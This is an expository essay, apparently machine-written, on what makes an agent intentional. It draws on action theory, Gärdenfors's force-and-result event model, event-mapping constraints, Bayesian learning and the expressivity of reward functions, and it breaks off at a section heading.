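# What makes an agent intentional: goals, predicted results, and the representation of what is acted on

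## What it means to call an agent intentional

An intentional agent is a system that selects actions because it predicts they will bring about a state it has as a goal. The notion comes from the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what people do and what happens to them, and linguists, psychologists and computer scientists now use versions of it. For example, a man named Oscar might push a table across a terrace until it stands against the wall, and a gale might later slide the same table along the same path to the same spot. Both exert a force on the table and move it in the same way, but only Oscar moves it in order to have it against the wall. An account of intentional agency has to explain what acting in order to achieve something consists of.

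### Agent and patient

In one ordinary sense of the word, Oscar and the gale are both agents. Linguists call the participant that brings about a change in an event the agent, and the one that undergoes it the patient. *Events and Causal Mappings Modeled in Conceptual Spaces* (Gärdenfors, 2020), the source of Oscar and his table, defines the agent as the thing that generates a force and the patient as the object whose properties that force changes. Either can be animate or inanimate. When a storm fells a tree, the storm is the agent and the tree is the patient. Some events, such as falling or raining, need no agent. Moral philosophers use "patient" differently, for a being that others can wrong.

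Some verbs allow fewer kinds of agent. *Agentività e telicità in GilBERTo* (2023), a study of an Italian language model, reports the linguist Cruse's view that anything that uses its own energy to perform an action is agentive, including certain machines and natural events. It then contrasts the English verb "kill", which accepts an inanimate subject such as an avalanche, with "murder", which does not. Linguists also treat the agent role as a cluster of properties, which *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (2023) lists: taking part in the event voluntarily, being sentient, causing a change in another participant, and existing independently of the event. The gale has only the last two.

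"Intentional" here means done for a purpose. It is easily confused with "intentionality", which philosophers use as a technical term for the property of being about something. Schöner and Tekülve, in *Autonomously learning beliefs is facilitated by a neural dynamic network*, define intentionality as the capacity of mental states to be about the world. Oscar's belief that the table is heavy has intentionality because it is about the table, but he does not hold it on purpose.

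*Intentional agency* (O'Brien, 2019) links the two notions by assuming that an intentional agent has states that are about things beyond themselves, and that these states help to generate and guide its purposeful behaviour. Some philosophers deny this claim about how purposes work. O'Brien also warns against equating purposeful behaviour with having a purpose in mind. Someone who scratches out the eyes in a rival's photograph seems to act purposefully, though they may have no purpose in mind.

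### The account in four parts

Four things distinguish Oscar from the gale. Each has its own source, and the full list draws on work in several fields rather than on any one author's definition.

An intentional agent must have a patient to act on, with properties that can change. Gärdenfors treats these properties as dimensions of a space and the result of an event as a change along them. A table has a position, an orientation and a colour, but if only its distance from the wall matters, one number describes it, such as 120 centimetres.

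There also has to be a goal region, the set of patient states that count as success. Oscar will be content with any gap under 5 centimetres, so his region runs from 0 to 5. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) defines an intention in this form, following the computer scientists Rao and Georgeff: it is a set of states $S_{\mathcal{I}}$ that the agent has committed itself to reach. The paper adds a condition on behaviour. Take an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment, and let $\pi$ be its policy, the rule that gives its action in each situation. If $S_{\mathcal{I}}$ is one of its intentions, then from every state $s$

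$$\Pr(\text{arrive in } S_{\mathcal{I}} \mid s, \pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \Pr(\text{arrive in } S_{\mathcal{I}} \mid s, \pi')$$

which means that no policy in the comparison set $\Pi$ gives a better chance of getting there. The paper treats a match in a given state as *evidence* of intentional behaviour, and the caution is right. A steady wind towards the wall might give the table as good a chance of arriving as anything could, and the wind would still intend nothing. Success, even optimal success, leaves out how the action came about.

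The agent must also predict what each available action would do to the patient. Gärdenfors's model of events maps the force applied, given counterforces such as friction, to the change that results. An agent that has learned some version of this mapping can use it for what-if reasoning. For example, it can imagine varying its push on a table while everything else stays fixed, and predict where the table would end up. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats this ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of agency, in both organisms and artificial systems.

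Finally, the agent must choose the action because of the prediction. A person could foresee where the table will go and push it for some other reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests for this by supposing that the outcome would happen whatever the agent did. If an alternative the agent did not choose would then have been at least as good for it, the agent acted in order to cause the outcome. If Oscar had known that a neighbour would put the table against the wall by evening, he might as well have stayed in his chair, so he pushed the table to get it there. If he had been pushing it for exercise, the neighbour's help would have made no difference to him. The paper's example is a recommender algorithm that shows addictive content to keep a user watching. If the user has fallen asleep with the app running, the algorithm collects its reward whatever it shows, and in that situation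 it does not intend to keep the user watching.

In symbols, let $p$ be the present state of the patient, $a$ an action, $c$ the counterforces, $G$ the goal region, and $\hat{f}$ the agent's estimate of the change that an action produces. Oscar chooses $a$ because

$$p + \hat{f}(a, c) \in G$$

With a long push he expects a change of −118 centimetres, which leaves a gap of 2. If a castor jams and the table stops halfway, the true mapping $f$ differs from Oscar's estimate $\hat{f}$ and he has failed, but he still meant the table to reach the wall. *The Reasons that Agents Act* likewise bases its comparison on the agent's subjective beliefs about causes and effects. For the gale there is a $p$, a $c$ and a true $f$, but no $\hat{f}$ and no $G$.

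### Beliefs and desires

Much of this restates the best-known modern theory of action in other terms. The American philosopher Donald Davidson set out that theory in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He opened by asking what relation holds between a reason and an action when the reason explains the action (quoted in Hieronymi 2011, *Reasons for Action*). His two main claims are that the primary reason for an action consists of a pro-attitude and a belief, related in the right way, and that this reason is a cause of the action (Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*).

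A pro-attitude, usually called a "desire" for short, is any favourable disposition towards actions of a certain kind, from a passing urge to a sense of duty. The belief is that this particular action is of that kind. For example, someone who flips a switch wants to light the room and believes that flipping this switch will light it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes this structure as a practical syllogism, in which one premise corresponds to the agent's goal and the other to the agent's view of how to attain it.

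The causal claim distinguishes the reason an agent acts on from other reasons the agent has. Oscar may want exercise, believe that pushing furniture is exercise, and still push the table only to clear the path. Both belief-desire pairs make the push sensible from his point of view, but for Davidson, *his reason* is the pair that caused him to push. Most philosophers of action have accepted some version of this, though Hieronymi thinks Davidson's answer has caused confusion about what reasons for action are. Another persistent problem for the theory is that the right belief and desire can cause the right movement through a fluke chain of events.

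Beliefs of the relevant kind correspond to predictions. To believe that a long push would bring the table to the wall is to hold one entry of $\hat{f}$. Desires correspond to goal regions. O'Brien describes a desire as a state that represents a way things could be and motivates behaviour to bring it about. Oscar's desire corresponds to a region because many different final positions of the table would satisfy it. Beliefs and desires also differ in how Oscar should handle a mismatch with the world. He should change his belief if the table isn't where he believed it was, but he moves the table if it isn't where he wants it.

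The four-part account does not match Davidson's exactly, and the differences affect which systems qualify. Davidson's pro-attitudes are directed toward kinds of action, and some actions, like whistling at work, aim at no change in any patient. The four-part account fits actions *on* something much better than it fits these. It also requires the agent to have some understanding of the alternatives, since the agent must predict what *each* action would do, whereas Davidson's agent needs a belief about the action it performs.

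Intention also requires commitment. Davidson at first held that to have an intention is to have the matching desire and belief. Philosophers of action now widely reject this reduction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia article reports, and give intentions their own role in planning and guiding action. Oscar can want the table against the wall all summer and know exactly how to get it there, yet never intend to move it. He lacks the commitment that Rao and Georgeff describe when they write of states that the agent has *committed* itself to reach. In the four-part account, the choice has to include this commitment.

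### Agents simpler than people

Davidson's theory took human beings as its model. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to treat human intentional action as the paradigm, and that this starting point makes it difficult to give positive accounts of more elementary forms of agency. If acting means moving because of a belief, a desire and perhaps an intention, then a creature without them can be described only by what it lacks. Davidson himself thought that having such attitudes requires language, which excludes animals altogether.

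One response is to start with the simplest agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes the "minimal agency" of Barandiaran and colleagues, for whom an agent is a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal. Bacteria qualify. Their goal is to continue existing, and they don't have to represent it. This is a positive account, but it describes something much simpler than what Oscar does.

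O'Brien works up from insects by asking what each one lacks. A bee might sense nectar and keep trying to fly towards it despite abundant evidence of a barrier it cannot pass. According to O'Brien, the state that registers the nectar triggers the flight directly. The bee could give up if it had a desire-like state that evidence of the barrier could suppress, and if it could also revise its information. The four-part account gives a more informative verdict on the original bee than "not a person": it has a patient or target and perhaps something like a goal region, but its flight does not depend on a prediction.

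O'Brien's cat is a harder case. It stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog, then retreats and waits. O'Brien stipulates that the cat cannot recognise that it has more than one option, and its fear leads directly to the retreat. O'Brien is still inclined to count it as an intentional agent, and to treat deciding between options as the mark of a sub-category of such agents. On a strict reading, the four-part account excludes this cat because the cat does not compare predicted results. Whether the account excludes real cats is an empirical question. Excluding a creature need not mean denying it every kind of agency. On the less demanding reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia article, the belief-desire theory describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for others.

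### Points in dispute

Philosophers disagree about how much an intentional agent must represent internally. Brinck and Gärdenfors, in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, make representation a condition, and distinguish cued representations, which stand for something present, from detached ones, which stand for something absent. An agent has a detached representation if it represents a table as already against the wall while the real one is still 120 centimetres away. Opponents point to driving and jazz improvisation, where people respond skilfully to the situation apparently without needing an inner model of it. Defenders reply that such skills usually serve longer-term plans, which are very hard to explain without representation.

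People who agree that goals require representation can disagree about what representing a goal involves. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea separates instrumentalist approaches, often inspired by Daniel Dennett, from realist ones. For instrumentalists, a system represents a goal if it shows a certain pattern of behaviour, so successfully predicting Oscar's behaviour is enough to justify talk of his goal. Realists require real internal representations that the system calculates with, so they also need to know what is going on in Oscar's head.

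A designed system also raises the question of whether its goals are its own. O'Brien holds that an intentional agent needs some causal independence from desires that its designer or biology gave it. She imagines a computer in which, given certain information, a designer-given desire has an 80% chance of being suppressed and a 20% chance of driving behaviour. The designer no longer directly determines what happens, but O'Brien doubts that this puts the computer in control; it may be only a site where causes operate. The doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to accounts of human action. Critics make nearly the same complaint about Davidson's successors, whose theory explains human action by mental events causing bodily ones and seems to leave the person out. Anyone who rejects the computer on this ground needs to show what Oscar has that the computer lacks. O'Brien tentatively suggests a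 first-person perspective, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent. She concedes that this condition, which the four-part account does not include, is far from secure.

### The order of a judgement

An observer can learn a good deal about a particular system before taking sides on any of this. The observer starts with the patient, the thing acted on, because a goal region is a set of patient states and can't be specified without knowing which of the patient's properties can change. After specifying the region, the observer asks whether the system picks its actions by predicting their results or by a method that needs less computation, such as habit, where a situation triggers behaviour because it worked before. The observer then asks whether the system represents the patient at all.

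The answers so far are conjectures about inner workings, so the observer tests them by interfering. The observer can block the path, arrange for the table to reach the wall anyway, or make the wall a bad place for it, and see whether the behaviour changes. If it changes in the right way, that is good evidence that the system acted for some result. But actions have many results. Oscar also scraped the tiles and woke the neighbour, so the observer has to separate what he aimed at from what he foresaw or caused by accident. The observer asks last whether the goals belong to the system or only to the observer's description of it, because both instrumentalists and realists will argue from the earlier findings.

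## Describing the thing acted on

To judge whether Oscar pushed the table for the sake of a result, an observer first needs a way to describe which results were possible. Warglien, Gärdenfors and Westera (2012) provide one in *Event structure, conceptual spaces and the semantics of verbs*, and come close to stating the whole four-part account. In the simplest case, they treat the goal region as part of the *patient space*, whose dimensions are the properties of the patient that can change. They developed this geometry to explain the meanings of verbs, but it applies to anything an agent can act on.

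### Properties as dimensions

The geometry comes from Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which he offers as a third way of representing information, alongside symbols and the connections between neurons. Each basic quality of an object, such as its weight or temperature, is a dimension. An object is a point with a value on every dimension, and the closer two points are, the more similar the objects.

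Psychologists call dimensions integral if one cannot give an object a value on one without giving it a value on the others. For example, an object with a hue must also have a brightness, and a sound with a pitch must also have a loudness. Hue and length are separable, because one can specify either without the other. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions, so colour is one domain and size is another.

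A property is a region of a domain. Gärdenfors argues that this region is convex, meaning that if two points belong to it, so does every point between them. Red is convex because any shade between two reds is also red. "Red or green" is not convex, and Warglien and colleagues observe that no adjective has that meaning. Convexity makes properties easier to learn, since someone who has seen two reds can infer that the shades between them are red too. A concept such as *apple* combines regions from several domains with information about how they correlate.

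Warglien and colleagues represent a change in an object as a vector from its starting point to its end point. When an apple ripens, for example, the vector runs from green towards red and from sour towards sweet. Sometimes the route matters too, so they describe crossing as a path made of several smaller changes. If Jane walks around the outside of a park from one gate to another, she has not crossed it, although she started and finished in the right places.

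### One vector for the push, another for the change

Gärdenfors and Warglien (2012), in *Using Conceptual Spaces to Model Actions and Events*, describe an action as a pattern of forces and a category of actions as a convex region of a separate action space, where walking lies closer to running than to throwing. Gärdenfors cites an experiment by Giese and Lappe, who blended recordings of movements such as walking, limping and marching and asked people to categorise the blends. The answers fit convex categories, though the experimenters had not set out to test for convexity.

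An event joins the two spaces. The two-vector model represents an event with two vectors and at least one object, the patient. The force vector represents the cause, and the result vector represents the change in the patient. When Oscar pulls a sledge up a hill, his pull is the force vector and the sledge's change of location is the result vector. The two vectors are not parallel, because gravity and friction also act on the sledge.

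If the forces balance, the result vector has zero length and the event is a state, as when a prop holds up a wall and nothing moves. Gärdenfors uses this case to explain how an omission can be a cause. His example is a scene from the film *A Night in Casablanca*, in which a policeman finds Harpo Marx leaning against a house and asks if he is holding it up. Harpo nods, the policeman chases him away, and the house collapses. The counterforces were already present, so the house fell once Harpo's force was gone.

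Cause and result need different spaces because they are different kinds of thing. A push is a force with a strength and a direction, but its results can include a change in a table's position, a noise or a warmer floor. Ordinary verbs follow the same division. "Push" and "wipe" describe what the agent does, while "move" and "clean" describe what happens to the patient, so a person can wipe a table without removing any fingerprints. Warglien and colleagues claim that no verb root describes both, because the connection between them is hard to learn. People are good at judging the forces of their own arms and at following a moving object, but the relation between force and movement varies with friction and other outside factors.

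The model also places causation inside a single event, whereas most accounts treat it as a relation between two events. Longer causal chains link several events. For example, when a driver turns the steering wheel, the wheel's rotation is the result of one event and the force that changes the car's direction in the next.

*Representing Causation* (Wolff, 2007) also builds on forces, with a dynamics model that characterises causation as a pattern of forces together with a position vector. One force comes from the "affector", such as the wind, and another from the patient, such as a boat under power. The two combine into a resultant. If the boat is heading elsewhere and the wind carries it to a buoy, the wind *causes* the boat to reach the buoy. If the boat is already heading for the buoy and the wind helps, the wind *enables* the boat to reach it. If the wind keeps the boat away, it *prevents*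 the boat from reaching the buoy.

Wolff's result vector is the same kind of vector as his force vectors. This works for boats, because a net force shows up as motion, but it can't represent a wall turning blue when someone paints it. The two-vector model can represent both, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to discover case by case how a force affects colour or temperature, whereas forces add up by a known rule.

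### The event mapping

The event mapping is the function $f$ that Oscar has to estimate when he predicts where a push will take his table. A box on a floor makes a simple example. The box can slide only along a straight line, so its patient space has one dimension, its position in centimetres. Let $u$ be the strength of a single push and $c$ the counterforce, which is mostly friction, in the same units. If $u$ is greater than $c$, the box moves

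$$d = 20(u - c)$$

centimetres in the direction of the push. Otherwise it stays put. With $c = 1$, a push of 6 moves it $20 \times 5 = 100$ centimetres, and on a rougher floor the same push achieves less.

| Push $u$ | Distance when $c = 1$ | Distance when $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 3 | 40 cm | 0 cm |
| 4.5 | 70 cm | 30 cm |
| 6 | 100 cm | 60 cm |

People who push boxes rarely know a formula like this. Gärdenfors, Jost and Warglien (2018) propose in *From Actions to Effects* that these people rely instead on three qualitative constraints, which event mappings usually satisfy.

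*Monotonicity* means that a larger force never leads to a smaller result, so long as the counterforces stay the same: if $u \le u'$, then $f(u) \le f(u')$. Someone who knows nothing about the floor can still predict that a harder push will not move the box less. Such predictions can also be chained. Pressing the accelerator speeds up the engine, and a faster engine speeds up the car, so a driver can ignore the engine and think only about the pedal and the car. The box satisfies monotonicity, although not strictly, since pushes of 0.5 and 1 both leave it where it was.

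Monotonicity can fail. A wheel that keeps turning returns to its starting position, and raising the angle of a throw lengthens the throw up to a point and then shortens it. Gärdenfors and colleagues reply that these events have monotonic parts. A stronger force turns the wheel faster, and at any fixed angle a stronger throw goes further. But if an observer can always divide an event until every part is monotonic, monotonicity becomes a rule for dividing events rather than a discovery about them. Gärdenfors and colleagues do make one falsifiable prediction, that events that violate the constraints take more mental effort to think about. They point out that the effort of processing a rotation grows roughly in proportion to the angle, while simple displacement seems to show no such increase.

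*Continuity* means that small changes in the force lead to small changes in the result. For every margin of error $\varepsilon > 0$ in the result, there is some $\delta > 0$ such that any force within $\delta$ of the original gives a result within $\varepsilon$. Continuity makes fine control possible. By monotonicity, a tennis player can be sure that a harder shot will not fall shorter, but she needs continuity to be sure that a slightly harder shot will go only slightly further. For the box, changing the push by $\delta$ changes the distance by at most $20\delta$, so a push within 0.1 of the right one moves the box to within 2 centimetres of the chosen spot.

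When someone bends a stick, more force bends it further until a tiny increase snaps it. The outcome therefore doesn't always change continuously with force, though it can still change monotonically, because even stronger forces also break the stick. Real boxes have a milder version of this problem, because friction with the floor is usually stronger when they are at rest than when they are sliding. Suppose the box needs a push of more than 2 to start moving, but the counterforce falls to 1 once it slides. A push of 2 does nothing, and a push barely above 2 moves it about 20 centimetres, so no single push moves it 10 centimetres.

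Snapping the stick causes a further difficulty, because degree of bend, the dimension that described the whole stick, does not apply to two separate pieces. Warglien and colleagues concede that their basic framework cannot express the changes involved in breaking, burning and melting, though they expect that it can be extended. If an agent might destroy the patient, the observer should include a value for "broken" in the patient space from the start.

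*Preservation of betweenness* means that intermediate forces lead to intermediate results. In a space with a distance measure $D$, a point $z$ lies between $x$ and $y$ if $D(x,y) = D(x,z) + D(z,y)$. The constraint requires $f(z)$ to lie between $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ whenever $z$ lies between $x$ and $y$. Gärdenfors explains its use with the example of throwing a basketball. If one throw falls short and a stronger one goes too far, the player tries something in between, and so learns about a whole range of throws from two attempts. The box satisfies the constraint. With $c = 1$, pushes of 3 and 6 move it 40 and 100 centimetres, and a push of 4.5 moves it 70.

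A monotonic mapping from one line to another, like the box's, also preserves betweenness, because if $x \le z \le y$, then $f(x) \le f(z) \le f(y)$. Gärdenfors and colleagues' claim that none of the three constraints follows from the others is therefore not quite right for such mappings.

With more dimensions, preserving betweenness is a severe extra requirement. Gärdenfors and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary Euclidean space of two or more dimensions it makes the mapping essentially linear, because straight lines have to map to straight lines. If the box can slide in any direction, again with $c = 1$, a push of 6 to the east moves it 100 centimetres east, and a push of 6 to the north moves it 100 centimetres north. The push halfway between them points north-east with a strength of about 4.24, and it moves the box about 65 centimetres, to a spot 46 centimetres east and 46 north of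 where it began. The midpoint of the line joining the first two end points is 50 east and 50 north, so the box misses the line by only 6 centimetres, but ordinary friction is still enough to break the constraint. Their informal version is safer, since it compares only forces that point in the same direction.

### Evidence from what people see

Wolff tested whether people's causal judgements follow the forces at work. He showed participants 3D animations of realistic objects, using a physics simulator to calculate every trajectory from force vectors he had entered. In some scenes, a motor and the wind acted together on a boat, and participants judged whether one force had caused, enabled or prevented the outcome. Wolff's first three experiments showed that these judgements depend on several forces.

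In Wolff's fourth experiment, people worked out the combined effect of the forces with a qualitative rule. Gärdenfors describes them as intuitively adding force vectors, but a qualitative rule requires less than vector addition. The finding is therefore better evidence for rough constraints such as monotonicity than for an exact mapping in people's heads. The ability to combine forces also takes time to develop. Gärdenfors reports a study by Göksun and colleagues in which children aged three to five predicted a ball's path well when one force acted on it, but mostly neglected a second force unless it pointed in the same direction as the first.

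The psychologist Albert Michotte used much simpler displays. One object moved across a screen and collided with another, which immediately moved off in the same direction. Adults saw the first object launch the second. This impression of causality disappeared if the second object moved only after a half-second delay, or if it moved off at an angle too different from the first object's path. Leslie and Keeble later found that six-month-old infants reacted differently to the immediate and delayed versions.

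Gärdenfors takes these results as evidence that people understand forces from early in life. Shapes on a screen exert no forces on each other, so viewers who perceive a force must supply it themselves. But they could also be responding to the visible timing and angle. Vicovaro, in *Causal reports*, treats everyday reports of causation as a blend of automatic visual impressions and inferences from intuitive physics, so a report of launching does not measure either one alone. The effect of the half-second delay is also hard to explain with the two-vector model. Warglien and colleagues left out an explicit time dimension and used the order of changes instead, but that order is the same in the immediate and delayed displays, and only the immediate one looks causal.

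Gärdenfors describes an experiment in which Runesson and Frykholm (1981) filmed a person lifting objects that weighed between 2 and 20 kilograms. Viewers saw only points of light that traced the lifter's movements, yet they judged the weights very accurately. Gärdenfors concludes that they inferred the lifter's forces from the movements and matched intermediate forces to intermediate weights. But the viewers needed only a relation in which force increases steadily with weight, so the result gives no special support to betweenness. The experiment is also only indirect evidence of how an agent decides how hard to push, because the viewers inferred a hidden force from a visible movement, while an agent has to predict the movement that a force will produce.

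### Learning the mapping, and the dispute over Bayesian models

Gärdenfors uses the boat to explain how a robot might learn an event mapping. The robot would first learn what the motor does on calm days, then add the wind as a counterforce and work out which motor force still gets the boat to its destination. If it met unknown counterforces, it could try various actions and interpolate between the results, relying on the three constraints. In 2020 he noted that nobody had implemented the event structure in a working system.

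He rejects the main alternative, Bayesian models, for both people and robots. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis about causes a probability and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Gärdenfors objects that people are poor at working out causes from data on which things occur together, even when there are only a few variables. They can also grasp a causal connection from a single instance, which he thinks a probabilistic model can hardly capture. And he argues that such models generally have no access to the forces that produce an action. Wolff (2010) quotes a definition of the sort that force theorists oppose, on which $C$ causes $E$ if

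$$P(E \mid C) > P(E \mid \neg C)$$

so that the effect is more probable with the cause than without it. The definition makes no reference to how $C$ brings $E$ about.

These objections hold against a learner that starts with only frequencies, but a Bayesian learner can start with more. Suppose it already knows that the box obeys $d = 20(u - c)$ and is unsure only of $c$. It pushes once with a strength of 6, and the box moves 100 centimetres. Leaving aside measurement error, every value of $c$ except 1 now has probability zero. One observation was enough because the learner already knew the rest of the equation. Monotonicity and continuity could also be part of this prior knowledge, and they would then be part of Bayesian reasoning rather than a replacement for it. Gärdenfors himself cites Waldmann's view that people bring prior hypotheses about causal structure to their learning.

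The constraints also do not include probabilities. If $c$ is 1 on half of all days and 3 on the other half, a push of 6 moves the box either 100 or 60 centimetres. An agent that cannot tell which value $c$ has that day needs the probability of each to choose well.

Forces and counterfactuals can also be combined. Gerstenberg's *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment* contrasts process theories, in which something such as force passes from cause to effect, with theories in which the effect depends on the cause. In the counterfactual simulation model, people judge a cause by simulating what would have happened without it. They need something like an event mapping to run this simulation.

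The account of intentional agency requires only that an agent predict what its actions will do to the patient. A probability distribution over results is such a prediction, though Gärdenfors may be right that people seldom calculate with exact probabilities.

### Choosing the patient

Many actions affect several things in turn. If John kicks a ball through a window, both the ball and the window change. Warglien and colleagues model such cases with a chain of vectors and distinguish the force John exerts from the force that reaches the window. English reflects this difference, since we can say that John hit the window with the ball but not that he kicked the window with it. An observer who considers only the ball will describe John's kick accurately but may miss what he was trying to do.

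The agent can also be its own patient. When Susanna walks across a room, she exerts a force on herself and changes her own position, so the patient space consists of her own properties. Brinck and Gärdenfors hold that full-blown intentionality requires detached self-awareness, which means representing oneself independently of the present context. Susanna would meet this condition if she could think about herself on the far side of the room or in another room, but not if she could only keep track of where her feet are now.

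The patient may be another person's mind. Gärdenfors counts commands, threats, insults and persuasive arguments as forces, and their results as changes in the hearer's cognitive or emotional state. Most theories of emotion include at least two dimensions that can describe emotional states, from negative to positive and from calm to excited. Wolff's last two experiments, on social causation, support treating social influences as forces. A woman wanted to cross a street to meet or avoid a man, and a police officer's directions either enabled or prevented her from doing so. Participants described these scenes in the same terms as purely physical ones.

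Warglien and colleagues call this extension metaphorical, and its weak point is the counterforce. Unlike a floor, people often resist pressure *because* it is pressure. Suppose that a listener's resistance grows with the pressure, so that $c = 1 + u^2/10$, and let $d$ now measure movement towards agreement. A push of 3 then produces 22 units of movement and a push of 5 produces 30, but a push of 8 produces only 12. The mapping would still be monotonic if the resistance were fixed, but the speaker cannot hold it fixed. An agent that acts on minds therefore needs to predict how the counterforce will change with the push. If it relies only on the rule that stronger arguments or threats have larger effects, it could badly misjudge its effect.

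### Choosing the properties

Warglien and colleagues include in the patient space whichever domains are relevant to the event. For Oscar's table, this meant only its distance from the wall. But relevance can depend on what the agent wants. In their example, a child hammers on a radiator to change the noise, while a plumber does so to change how the radiator works. An observer who records only the sound will understand why the child is hammering but not why the plumber is.

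The goal is a region of the patient space, so the observer seems to need to know the goal to choose the dimensions of that space, which would be circular. The observer can avoid this by starting with every measurable property that the agent's actions could change, and dropping a property only after finding that the agent behaves the same way however that property changes. This takes more work and makes the event mapping harder to learn, but it keeps a guess about the goal out of the description of the patient.

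Correlated properties need particular care. Warglien and colleagues note that a fruit's colour and taste change together, so it is efficient to combine them into a single domain of ripeness. This works for describing fruit, but it could hide which property an agent is seeking. An animal that seeks red fruit and one that seeks sweet fruit behave identically until they meet a fruit that is red and sour.

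The observer also has to decide whose dimensions to use. Gärdenfors distinguishes scientific dimensions from phenomenal ones, which describe how things appear to a perceiver. Even scientific dimensions depend on theory. Weight normally has no values below zero, but chemists who believed in phlogiston, a supposed substance released in burning, once considered negative weights to rescue their theory. Scientific dimensions are the natural choice for the true event mapping, but the agent's own predictions may use different ones. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on petals, so an observer who records only the colours humans see may find no difference between the flowers a bee visits and the ones it passes over.

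## Stating the goal

After describing the patient, an observer can write down what the agent is trying to do to it. Researchers write goals as regions of states, reward functions, preference orderings or programs. Some goals that fit easily into one form cannot be expressed in another, so the observer's choice of form limits which goals they can find.

### Regions of states

Suppose Oscar wants to slide the box to somewhere between 90 and 110 centimetres from its starting point. That interval is his goal region. With $c = 1$, a push of strength $u$ moves the box $20(u - 1)$ centimetres, so he succeeds if

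$$90 \le 20(u - 1) \le 110, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 5.5 \le u \le 6.5$$

On the rougher floor, where $c = 3$, he needs a push between 7.5 and 8.5. No single push works on both floors, but his goal is the same on both. This is a good reason to state the goal in terms of the patient rather than the action.

The goal region and the set of successful pushes are both unbroken intervals. In general, if an event mapping $f$ preserves betweenness and the goal region is convex, the set of successful actions is also convex. Let $G$ be the goal region and let $S$ be the set of actions $u$ for which $f(u)$ lies in $G$. Take any two actions $x$ and $y$ in $S$, and any $z$ between them. Because $f$ preserves betweenness, $f(z)$ lies between $f(x)$ and $f(y)$. Both of those results are in $G$, and $G$ is convex, so $f(z)$ is in $G$ too, which means $z$ is in $S$. Starting the box somewhere else shifts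 every result by the same amount, which doesn't affect the proof.

Gärdenfors and colleagues connect convexity with learning by generalisation, and the proof shows why. If pushes of 5.6 and 6.4 have both worked, Oscar can rely on every push between them without trying any. Suppose instead that he would accept the box on either of two mats, one at 40 to 50 centimetres and the other at 90 to 110. Pushes of 3.2 and 6 both succeed, but a push of 4.6 leaves the box on bare floor at 72 centimetres, so he has to learn the two mats separately. Avoidance goals have the same difficulty, since keeping the box out of an interval leaves acceptable positions on either side of it.

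The proof doesn't guarantee that any action succeeds. If the box sticks and then jumps at least 20 centimetres, no single push puts it between 5 and 15 centimetres, so the set of successful pushes is empty (an empty set counts as convex). The proof fails where friction doesn't preserve betweenness, as when the box can slide in any direction. For example, the goal could be a strip of floor 10 centimetres wide, centred on the line joining the points where the box stops after a push of 6 due east and a push of 6 due north. Both pushes succeed, but the push halfway between them lands the box just outside the strip.

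A region also does not rank the results inside it or the results outside it. For Oscar's region, 91 centimetres is as good as 100, and 89 is as bad as 300. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) raises a similar problem with a small grid that contains a flag and a fire. If the task is only to reach the flag as quickly as possible, it does not distinguish between failing by walking straight into the fire and failing by standing at the start for ever.

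### Reward functions

A reward function can make such distinctions because it assigns numbers. The simplest one for the box gives 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside. Its reward space is {0, 1}, and it contains the same information as the region. If we also subtract 0.1 for each unit of force, the best single push, 5.5, scores $1 - 0.55 = 0.45$. If the penalty is 0.2 per unit, the same push scores −0.1, and Oscar does better by leaving the box alone. The region alone doesn't specify when reaching the goal takes too much force to be worthwhile.

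The word "goal" becomes ambiguous once rewards are available. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, use the word both for maximising total reward and for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. The computer scientist Richard Sutton connects the two uses with his *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives as reward.

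Abel and colleagues tested the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. They considered only *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current state and action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. Alice's task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they proved that some combinations of task and environment have no Markov reward function that conveys the task.

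One of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, with any direction allowed. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. A simpler task of the same kind shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose an agent alternates between a red room and a blue room whatever it does, and must press a different button in each. Let $V(i,j)$ be its total reward for pressing button $i$ in the red room and button $j$ in the blue one. A Markov reward cannot depend on what happened in the other room, so the total is a sum, $R(i) + B(j)$, and therefore

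$$V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2)$$

The left side adds up the two acceptable policies and the right side the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, because the pairs have the same sum.

If the state includes the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for pressing a different one expresses the task perfectly. The limit Abel and colleagues found therefore applies to a reward function together with a description of the states, not to the reward function alone. An observer who leaves the agent's memory out of that description might wrongly conclude that no reward could account for its behaviour.

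They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble tasks that anyone wants done, so these fractions are weak evidence about ordinary goals. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward function for a given task, or establish that none exists, provided the reward space is infinite. If rewards can take only finitely many values, the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for it.

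Rewards can also express too much, because a reward can specify behaviour completely without specifying the result that the behaviour is for. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that we can directly reward any policy that fixes one action for each state, by giving +1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for each that doesn't. Someone could reward Oscar in this way for pushing with a strength of 6. On the rougher floor, he would still collect his reward even though the box stopped at 60 centimetres.

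### Preference orderings

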